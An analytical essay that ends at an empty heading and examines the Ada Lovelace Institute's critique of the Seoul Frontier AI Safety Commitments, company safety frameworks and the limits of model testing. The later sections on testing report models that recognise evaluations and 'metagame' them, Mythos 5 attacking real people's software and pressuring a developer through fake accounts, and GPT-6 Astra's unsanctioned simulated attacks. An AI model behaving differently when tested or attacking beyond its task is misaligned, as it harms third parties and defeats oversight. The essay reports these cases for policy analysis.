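# The Ada Lovelace Institute's assessment of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

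## What was agreed in Seoul and what the institute said

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, holds that AI companies should not decide for themselves which of their models are safe. It argues that safety testing means little unless a public body has the legal power to demand access to a model and block its release. The institute published most of this argument four days before sixteen AI companies announced voluntary safety promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its case against voluntary arrangements in general is therefore separate from its comments on the Seoul promises, which are much shorter.

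### The institute before Seoul

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with partners including the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The foundation still funds the institute's work. The institute's *Our funders* page also lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and the philanthropic organisation Luminate, but no AI companies.

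In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its agenda centred on "extreme risks" that could follow if people misused the most advanced AI systems or lost control of them. The institute thought this too narrow. "AI safety" had no agreed definition, it pointed out in a briefing published shortly before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), and the term could reasonably cover four kinds of harm:

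- harms in the supply chain, such as poor labour practices or the environmental cost of building AI
- accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or a system that discriminates when it sifts job applications
- misuse, such as the deliberate production of misinformation
- structural harms, such as the concentration of a market in a few companies

This scope still included extreme risks, although the institute noted that harms from technologies that do not yet exist are difficult or impossible to prove.

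The briefing also contains an early version of the institute's case against self-regulation. The institute reasoned that if AI transforms the economy, as the government expected, it will play a role like that of medicines, aviation, energy and finance. In Britain, each of those sectors has a regulator with legal powers, and none relies on voluntary standards alone. The government had just published a list of safety practices for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The institute welcomed the list but wrote that such practices "should not be seen as a substitute for hard regulation". It also cited climate policy as a warning, because governments had for decades treated a known danger as a research question instead of regulating it.

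This argument depends on AI becoming so fundamental, which the institute itself called "plausible – if far from guaranteed". Someone who expects much less of AI could accept every comparison in the briefing and still see no need for a regulator on the scale of the one for medicines.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, joint hosts of the second summit, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024), a TechRepublic article, gives the companies' home countries. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from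 China. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a "world first" for so many leading companies from different parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has three intended outcomes and eight numbered undertakings. Several of the undertakings depend on a "threshold", the level at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it.

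| Outcome | No. | What each company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | Assess the risks of its models across their life cycle, including before release |
| | II | Set thresholds for severe risks and check whether a model has breached them |
| | III | Explain how it will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, not develop or release the model at all |
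| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Keep to undertakings I–V, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources |
| 3. Transparency | VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out I–VI, with exceptions, and share more detail with trusted actors "as appropriate" |
| | VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its safety framework and its adherence to that framework |

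Five of the eight undertakings concern risk management and only one concerns accountability. That one covers internal roles and whether the people in them have enough resources, and it gives no outside body anything to enforce. The transparency promise has a wide exception. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes that judgement in the first instance, but it should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

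The companies affirmed a list of current good practices alongside the eight undertakings. The practices include attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting unreleased models from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks. This promise is the easiest to check, and its deadline was the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. Some companies already had a framework.

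The text calls the commitments "voluntary", contains no penalty and creates no body to monitor compliance. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change in public. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* article reports that a spokesperson for the technology department, asked when the government would push for mandatory commitments, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, was among the supporters who wanted more. In the UK government's press release, he praised the commitments as an important step but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

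The UK government added more signatories to its official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, shortly before the French summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the developer Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

### The ministerial statement

On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, governments made their own agreement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It was signed by a representative of the European Union and ministers of 27 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China took part in the summit but did not sign, as Jackson noted, although a Chinese company had joined the Seoul commitments a day earlier. On safety, the ministers recognised dangers such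 as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and planned joint work on risk thresholds. The section on innovation covers public services, research and access to AI resources for small firms, and the section on inclusivity covers education and the fair sharing of benefits with developing countries. The ministers "recognize", "encourage" and "plan" throughout, and the statement places no legal duty on any company.

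### The institute's statements in order of date

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its main text, the blog post *Safety first?*, on 17 May 2024, before the Seoul commitments. It is about the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 to test advanced models. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised to let AISI examine their newest models ahead of release. Half a year later, the post reports, three of the four major developers had not given AISI the access it requested. The institute argued that tests of a model cannot by themselves show that the products built on it are safe, and that AISI needed legal powers to replace the voluntary arrangement.

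Seoul appears in the post only as the place where policymakers would meet the following week. The post does not cover thresholds or safety frameworks, because the companies had not yet announced the commitments. The complaint about access applies only partly to those commitments. At Bletchley the companies promised to open their models to a public tester, whereas at Seoul they promised to write and publish rules for themselves, and to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate". The complaint about power applies fully, since neither arrangement gives a public body any legal power over a company that breaks its promises.

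Ten governments and the EU signed a declaration at the summit on 21 May. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* article on the declaration quotes the post on "the limits of the voluntary regime". The article dates the post to mid-May, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the passage for a reaction to the summit.

Francine (Fran) Bennett, then the institute's interim director, responded to the companies' promises in a comment to The Guardian, which Jackson reproduced in TechRepublic on 24 May. "Companies determining what is safe and what is dangerous ..." Bennett said. Bennett called it "great to be thinking about safety and establishing norms", but said the norms now needed "some teeth", meaning regulation, as well as institutions able "to draw the line from the perspective of the people affected" and "not of the companies building the things".

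Bennett objected that companies were free to decide both where danger begins and how to respond to it. Bennett did not dismiss the commitments, but treated them as norms that lack enforcement. The comment mentions neither testing nor pre-market approval, the rule that a product may not be released until a regulator has allowed it, which is central to *Safety first?*. The Guardian's newsletter of 28 May, *What we learned from the global AI summit in South Korea* (2024), placed Bennett's first sentence directly after the objection that "none of these agreements have teeth". That objection is the journalist's and covers everything that companies and governments had signed in Seoul, whereas Bennett's words are about companies.

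Bennett was more positive about another announcement at the summit, £8.5 million of British grants for safety research. In The Guardian's *Seoul summit showcases UK's progress on trying to make advanced AI safe* (22 May 2024), Bennett called the money a good start and saw it as a move towards a broader idea of safety, because "safety isn't something you can sufficiently test for in a lab". The institute had held this position since before Bletchley, and it thought the government had moved some way towards it.

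Matt Davies, the institute's UK public policy lead, gave a fuller response in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. He granted that the agreements helped to set a direction and signalled the need for responsible AI. But he said that trade unions and civil society groups had too small a role at the summit, as at Bletchley, and that governments should take statutory powers before negotiating standards, not afterwards. Davies said the institute would welcome governments adding accountability to the agreements later, but warned that delay might leave the public with rules that had "largely been set by industry", at a point when governments no longer had the leverage to reshape them. He argued that companies have the stronger position in a voluntary system because "they can simply decide to walk away".

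Bennett considered the commitments incomplete, but Davies went further and suggested they could do some harm if they determine the content of later laws. In support, Davies cited the history of medicines regulation, where governments set a high bar for approval early and the detailed standards followed.

The institute appears not to have issued its own press statement on the Seoul commitments or the ministerial statement, and neither Bennett nor Davies assessed the ministerial statement separately.

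Two longer publications followed in the same year. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a July report on how companies and others test foundation models, draws on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. The interviews ran from January to April, before the Seoul commitments were made. An appendix is still closely relevant because it discusses "responsible scaling policies", documents in which a developer states what dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies closely resemble the safety frameworks that the sixteen companies promised. Some interviewees hoped that they would make decisions inside companies more deliberate and start a "race to the top". Others doubted that they would survive commercial competition. The appendix records expert opinion, and many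 of its points rest on one or two interviewees, whom the institute does not name.

In *New rules?*, which the institute published on 31 October, Smakman and Davies (2024) returned to the comparison with other sectors that the institute had begun before Bletchley. The report draws on the regulation of financial services, pharmaceuticals and climate change mitigation, according to MLex's *UK should look to existing regulation as model for AI* (2024). MLex also describes the report's call for regulators with the power to take bold action on AI products, which is a lesson from those sectors rather than a finding about the Seoul commitments. Smakman and Davies also saw faults in the older regulators. *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, highlights their concern about staff who move between regulators and the companies they oversee, drawn by the salaries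 that technology firms can pay.

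## Who decides what counts as safe

Bennett's main objection to the Seoul commitments was that companies decide both what is dangerous and what to do about it. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Companies set the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable.
2. Companies judge whether a model has reached a threshold.
3. Companies choose what to do if it has.
4. Companies have a commercial interest in releasing their models.
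5. Therefore, institutions that act for the people affected should draw the line instead.

Bennett stated the first three steps more or less outright but only implied the commercial interest. The conclusion also depends on a step Bennett left out, which is that a public institution would decide what counts as safe better than the companies do.

In the same interview, in The Guardian's *First Companies Sign Up to AI Safety Standards* (2024), Bennett also warned that the longer the codes stayed voluntary, the greater the risk that companies would ignore them. If every company kept every promise, that warning would prove wrong, but companies would still be deciding for the public how much danger is acceptable.

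### What the text leaves to companies

Undertaking II largely supports the claim that companies set the thresholds. Under its terms, companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and respect international agreements that those governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. But a company can consult its government, reject the advice and still comply. The people who would bear the risk have no role unless a company counts them among its trusted actors.

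Companies can even choose what a threshold measures. The definitions at the end of AGORA's copy of the text allow thresholds based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards and the setting in which people use a model. One company could set its threshold at a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, and another at a certain probability of mass casualties. It would be hard to say which was stricter. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common definition.

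The company also judges whether its model has reached the threshold. Undertaking IV lets companies continue only if "they assess" that residual risk, the risk left over after safeguards, would stay below it, so a company that honestly but wrongly finds the risk low has kept its promise. Under Undertaking I, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations, but only "as appropriate". However, the definitions state that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and outsiders could use that sentence to challenge a company if they had the evidence.

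The claim that companies choose their own response is less accurate. Under undertaking IV, a company commits not to develop or release a model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold the company has set. Bengio specifically praised this promise in the UK government's press release.

However, the company can change what counts as safe, because the preamble lets it revise its approach to any of the eight undertakings if it publishes its reasons, and it doesn't need anyone else to accept them.

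### Whom companies answer to

In the Seoul text, companies promise to be "accountable", which can mean very different things. A company answers to itself when someone inside it can overrule the team that wants to release a model. It answers to the public when it publishes enough for outsiders to criticise it and has reason to care about the criticism. It answers to a regulator only when a public body can demand evidence, reach its own verdict and impose a penalty.

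Undertaking VI covers only internal accountability. Undertakings VII and VIII make companies partly answerable to the public, as does the duty to explain changes of approach. But each company decides for itself when the exception for commercial secrets applies, and it could comply with undertaking VIII by explaining that no outsiders take part in its risk assessment. The commitments do not make companies answerable to a regulator.

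Bennett also complained to The Guardian that companies could keep their training data completely secret, although biased or incomplete data carries known risks. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, replied that AISI could examine a finished model and see whether it posed a risk. That depends on how much testing can reveal and on companies continuing to grant access they were free to refuse.

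### The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters argued that a voluntary agreement could achieve things that a law could not, at least in 2024. Few of them claimed that the commitments were enforceable.

One of these was reach, since a British statute would have had little power over model development in Beijing or Abu Dhabi. According to The Guardian, the British government saw the signatures of Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute as a benefit of the lighter-touch approach, because their home countries had been less willing to bind national champions to safety regulation. Bennett also welcomed promises from Chinese and Emirati companies.

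Supporters also thought the science was too young for fixed rules. A legislature that wrote detailed tests into law in 2024 might well have chosen tests that soon became useless. Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in technology and society at the University of Toronto, said in the UK government's press release that governments lacked the visibility to assess frontier risks. She welcomed the added transparency and the room for change. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether each company was doing enough.

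Others saw the commitments as preparation for law. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and Bengio welcomed them on the understanding that regulation would follow. The institute's position is close to this one and differs mostly on order, since Davies wanted governments to take legal powers before negotiating standards with companies.

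### How many companies published a framework

Twelve of the twenty companies that have signed the commitments have published a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two are Magic and Nvidia. Of the remaining eight companies, IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai had published nothing when METR compiled the list.

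The deadline seems to have had an effect. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first in the month of the Seoul summit. The other nine followed. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's to 8 February, just before the French summit opened in Paris on 10 February. That timing is hard to explain without the promise made in Seoul. But the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that month that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had still fallen short of at least part of that promise.

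The argument from reach has fared worst. METR's list of published frameworks includes none of the three Chinese signatories and only one of the two Emirati ones, G42. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, convened seven outside experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *AI Safety Index* found that Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Z.ai scored 0.88 out of 4.3 across all areas of safety, almost the same as the 0.87 scored by Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese rival that never signed.

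### What the frameworks are worth

The most detailed study of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, sets and justifies its thresholds, reduces the risks and governs its own decisions. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

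The Future of Life Institute's reviewers instead gave letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Future of Life Institute: grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
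| Microsoft | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | not graded |
| Zhipu.ai (Z.ai) | no framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | no framework | F |

These results are not fully independent of each other, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in this area. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. Stelling and colleagues measured written promises against a deliberately demanding standard, so a company with good practices but few written details would score badly.

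Even so, the scores help to test the defence that the science is young. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best provisions would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and immature science is a poor excuse for that because banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. It is a better excuse for vague thresholds. Even the combined best provisions would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet.

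Vague thresholds strengthen Bennett's objection. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed such a threshold, although under the Seoul text they should be able to.

It is also usually unclear who inside a company makes the final decision. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can make decisions without it, and the board can reverse them. A few companies invite outside scrutiny. G42 promises an annual external audit, and Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year that checks whether it followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

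### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported the omission two weeks later and noted that Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023. A short card appeared 22 days after the release, according to TIME, and a 17-page document with details of the evaluations followed on 28 April.

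That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They also objected that Google had not confirmed whether government bodies such as AISI had tested the model. They wanted Google to publish safety reports on a set timetable, name its outside testers and treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.

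Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. But it told TIME that AISI had received the model only after the release. In April, a Google product manager had explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental", although Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

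The commitments do not settle who was right. Companies promised to report publicly what their models can do and where they fall short, but the text sets no deadline and does not define deployment. Google was not late on a literal reading, but a more natural reading suggests it was, because a detailed safety report loses much of its value if it arrives a month after the public gets the model. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because undertaking VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders take part, and the April document mentioned external testers without naming them. But nobody had the authority to rule on either point, so Google's own reading stood.

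OpenAI used a different kind of discretion when it said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", as Nolan recounts. The claim was defensible, since other OpenAI models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks and the Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI. This choice is not part of Bennett's argument, but it comes before all the others, because a company that decides a model is not frontier AI need not compare it with any threshold.

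xAI's conduct is harder to defend. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its own framework promised to share evaluation results.

### Frameworks that changed

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version in August left them out. Between the two, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capabilities, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The new version also dropped a promise to let outsiders test xAI's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. It does not follow that Grok 4's results caused them, but a company that sets its own thresholds can remove one after a model has passed it.

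In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, and it explained the change. It would now only consider a pause, and would decide partly based on what competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general.

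It is debatable whether such changes break the Seoul commitments. In Undertaking IV, companies commit not to develop or release a model whose risks they cannot keep below the thresholds, with no exception for what rivals do. Yet the preamble lets companies revise their approach to that undertaking if they give reasons. A company can therefore weaken the most important promise in the text and still argue that it has complied.

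Some frameworks have improved. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's describes in more detail how disasters might come about. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies made these updates as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so the improvements cannot be attributed to the Seoul commitments alone.

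Companies have also shown some restraint at their own expense. The Future of Life Institute's index reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not whether to release one, but a company that always put sales first would have accepted the terms. The index also reports that in the first half of 2026 companies judged some new capabilities too consequential to release without robust restrictions.

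Such decisions are evidence against a strong version of the premise about commercial interest. The pledges that now depend on competitors' behaviour support the premise, and the fairest reading is that competition weakens companies' restraint but doesn't always overcome it. Anthropic's refusal does not weaken the premises about who decides, because the company itself chose which uses to rule out and could have chosen otherwise. Bennett's warning that companies might ignore voluntary codes came true for about a third of the signatories. More often, companies published a framework and kept the freedom to interpret or rewrite it.

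### The governments' own thresholds

None of this shows that a public institution would do better. Governments had a chance to try, because the ministerial statement also contained a threshold pledge. In paragraph 1.2, the ministers acknowledged a role in identifying the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Under paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4, such risks could come from a model that gives meaningful help to people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

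Under paragraph W3, governments would work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The UK government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. That makes the plan sound firmer than it was, because the ministers intended to work on proposals but did not promise to adopt any.

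The pledge would have partly answered Bennett's objection, because elected governments would have helped to set the threshold and groups that speak for the public would have taken part in the discussion. But the companies would have taken part too, and the ministers aimed only to define when a risk is severe. Under undertaking II, each company would still have decided when a severe risk becomes intolerable.

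The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. Its main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, covered topics such as access to AI, jobs and energy use, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it. Governments do not appear to have agreed on thresholds by late 2026 either. The institute could reply that this did not test its proposal, because ministers gave no public body the task of setting thresholds or the power to enforce them. Still, the companies kept their deadline better than the governments did, since most of them at least published something.

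## Whether testing can show that a model is safe

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and AISI and the companies rely mainly on evaluations to find out. In 2024 testers mostly used red-teaming and benchmarking. Benchmarking means giving a model a fixed set of questions and comparing its score with those of other models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged in *Safety first?* that such tests have some value, but gave three reasons they cannot show by themselves that a model is safe. Developers can game the tests, the version tested may differ from the version sold, and safety depends on who uses a product and where. This argument is separate from Bennett's objection about who decides, and much of it would still hold if a public body ran every test.

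### The evidence in *Under the radar?*

The institute set out its evidence two months later in *Under the radar?*, based on its literature review and 16 expert interviews from early 2024. The blog post presumably drew on a wider group, since it mentions conversations with "dozens of leading figures", including specialists in other sectors such as pharmaceuticals.

Interviews with people who build and run tests are a good way to learn how tests go wrong and how companies use the results internally. But 16 interviews and a literature review can't show how often developers game tests, or how often a model that passed went on to cause harm. The interviewees were also describing models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which is now old.

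The government helped to shape the research questions. According to *Evaluation of foundation models*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's web page for the project, a research programme of the Department for Culture, Media and Sport funded the work through UKRI, the national research funding agency, and the institute followed UKRI's "initial hypotheses and output requests". According to the page, the findings do not represent the department's views. They reflected poorly on a government that had made testing the centre of its AI safety policy.

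The Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluations are useful for understanding models and deserve more investment. It was confident that "sufficient effort and rigour" could overcome many of their problems. However, it concluded that evaluations need support from other measures, such as incident reporting and monitoring after release. One reason is that nobody yet understands foundation models well enough to explain why a test result should hold outside the test, as engineers and medical researchers often can in their fields. Interviewees also said that a worrying result did not always lead a company to change a product or delay its release.

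These findings are milder than the blog post's claim that testing is "meaningless" without the power to block a release. The interviews support the view that tests are insufficient, but a test has some value if the public learns something new from it about a dangerous model, even if nobody can stop the release.

### Gaming the tests

A developer can train a model on the questions that testers will later use, in which case the score partly measures memory. The institute compared this to seeing an exam paper before the exam. A developer can also choose which tests to run. Many evaluators told the institute that commercial incentives lead companies to prioritize testing for performance and for failures that would embarrass them over testing for failures that might do more harm to society.

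The institute suggested that governments keep some tests secret. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes another way to make tests harder to memorise. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without planting any route for an attacker, so there was no intended solution for a model to have learned. Both OpenAI models still broke in.

Neither method solves the problem that models can notice when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This problem has become more prominent since 2024. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming" in evaluations, which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of just doing the task.

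An accident at AISI shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. It targeted real people outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve the code.

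AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the test therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real.

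Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test. If they were aware of it, the better results are weak evidence of safety. The institute had worried about developers cheating, and its conclusion is stronger if a test can mislead even when nobody cheats.

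### The version tested and the version sold

Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. The institute gave the example of GPT-4, saying that a test of the version OpenAI first offered through its programming interface might reveal little about a later version inside a consumer product. It warned that this left public testers open to a "bait-and-switch", in which they examine one model while the public gets another. An ordinary update could have the same effect without any intent to deceive.

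Companies now release one model in several forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, passes queries on some sensitive topics to an older, less capable model, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. A test of Mythos 5 therefore shows what the underlying model can do, but not what the public could get from Fable 5.

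Testers often deliberately examine a less protected version of a model. AISI disabled the cybersecurity safeguards for its Zero Energy tests and warned that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. The Ada Lovelace Institute had feared the opposite: that testers would see a safer model than the public did. Testing without safeguards helps estimate the damage someone could do after bypassing them, but not how hard they would be to bypass.

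One answer is to test several versions of a model, as SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) distinguishes safeguards trained into the model from classifiers, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. SecureBio received the first versions on 26 October. Throughout testing, the versions with full safeguards refused requests for help with evading biological screening, but an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and it released the model on 17 November.

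The case confirms that versions of the same model can differ sharply. It is also evidence against the views of the institute's more pessimistic interviewees, because an outside test led a company to change its model before release, even though no law required it. But SecureBio could compare the versions only because OpenAI supplied them.

### The product and its setting

The institute considered its third reason perhaps the most fundamental. It argued that safety is not a property of a model in isolation, so testing GPT-4 reveals very little about the safety of an app built on it. It suggested that AISI study tools such as the AI Red Box, which the British government was piloting, and how they affect the people who use them. If such a tool summarised documents for officials, a laboratory test could measure how often the summaries contained mistakes, but not whether busy officials would still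 check them.

This is convincing for everyday harms such as discrimination or over-reliance, but less so for the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address. If a model can plan a serious attack on a computer network, the typical user matters much less, because one malicious user may be enough. A laboratory test can find such an ability, but failing to find it doesn't prove that the model is safe, since better prompts or tools might bring the ability out later.

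One such warning comes from AISI's pre-release tests of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assigned task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Another AI system simulated the whole scenario, and AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. The result is some evidence of what the model is inclined to try, but little evidence of how often the public version would succeed.

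AISI has also moved away from the broad view of safety that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Michael Birtwistle, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director for law and policy, told Fortune that a "more pared back approach" could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. He was also unsure whether the government still had a plan for those harms outside AISI (Meyer, 2025).

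### The dispute over access in 2024

Testers also depend on companies for access to models. When companies did grant access in 2024, evaluators could usually only send prompts through a programming interface and read the answers. They could not inspect the training data. The institute argued that without this data, it is very hard to tell whether a model might have unforeseen dangerous abilities, or whether the developer could have done more to prevent them. Testers also struggle to check whether a model has already seen their questions. Testing a model with its safeguards off, as AISI now does, gives a fuller picture but does not replace access to the training data.

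In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share. At Bletchley that November, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Inflection AI joined them in a wider arrangement. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, the arrangement included plans for government tests before and after release.

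The institute cites only "recent reporting" for its statement that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the access it requested. The source was most likely an April 2024 Politico article. Politico wrote, citing four people close to the matter, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let AISI test its next models before release. Anthropic appears to have been the third company. If so, the claim rests largely on anonymous sources, and the four developers include Meta, which was not one of the four that the institute named in the same post as having made the promise.

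Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, responded but did not deny the report. He told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American safety institute. AISI published its first test results that May, shortly before the Seoul summit, according to its *Fourth progress report*, but they covered models that were already public.

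The Seoul texts did not solve this problem. Undertaking I commits companies to consider the context in which they deploy a model, and the ministerial statement also mentions deployment contexts, so both are in line with part of the institute's argument about setting. The companies also promised to consider the results of outside evaluations, but neither text gives AISI or any other outside body a right to access a model.

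### How AISI lost and regained access in 2026

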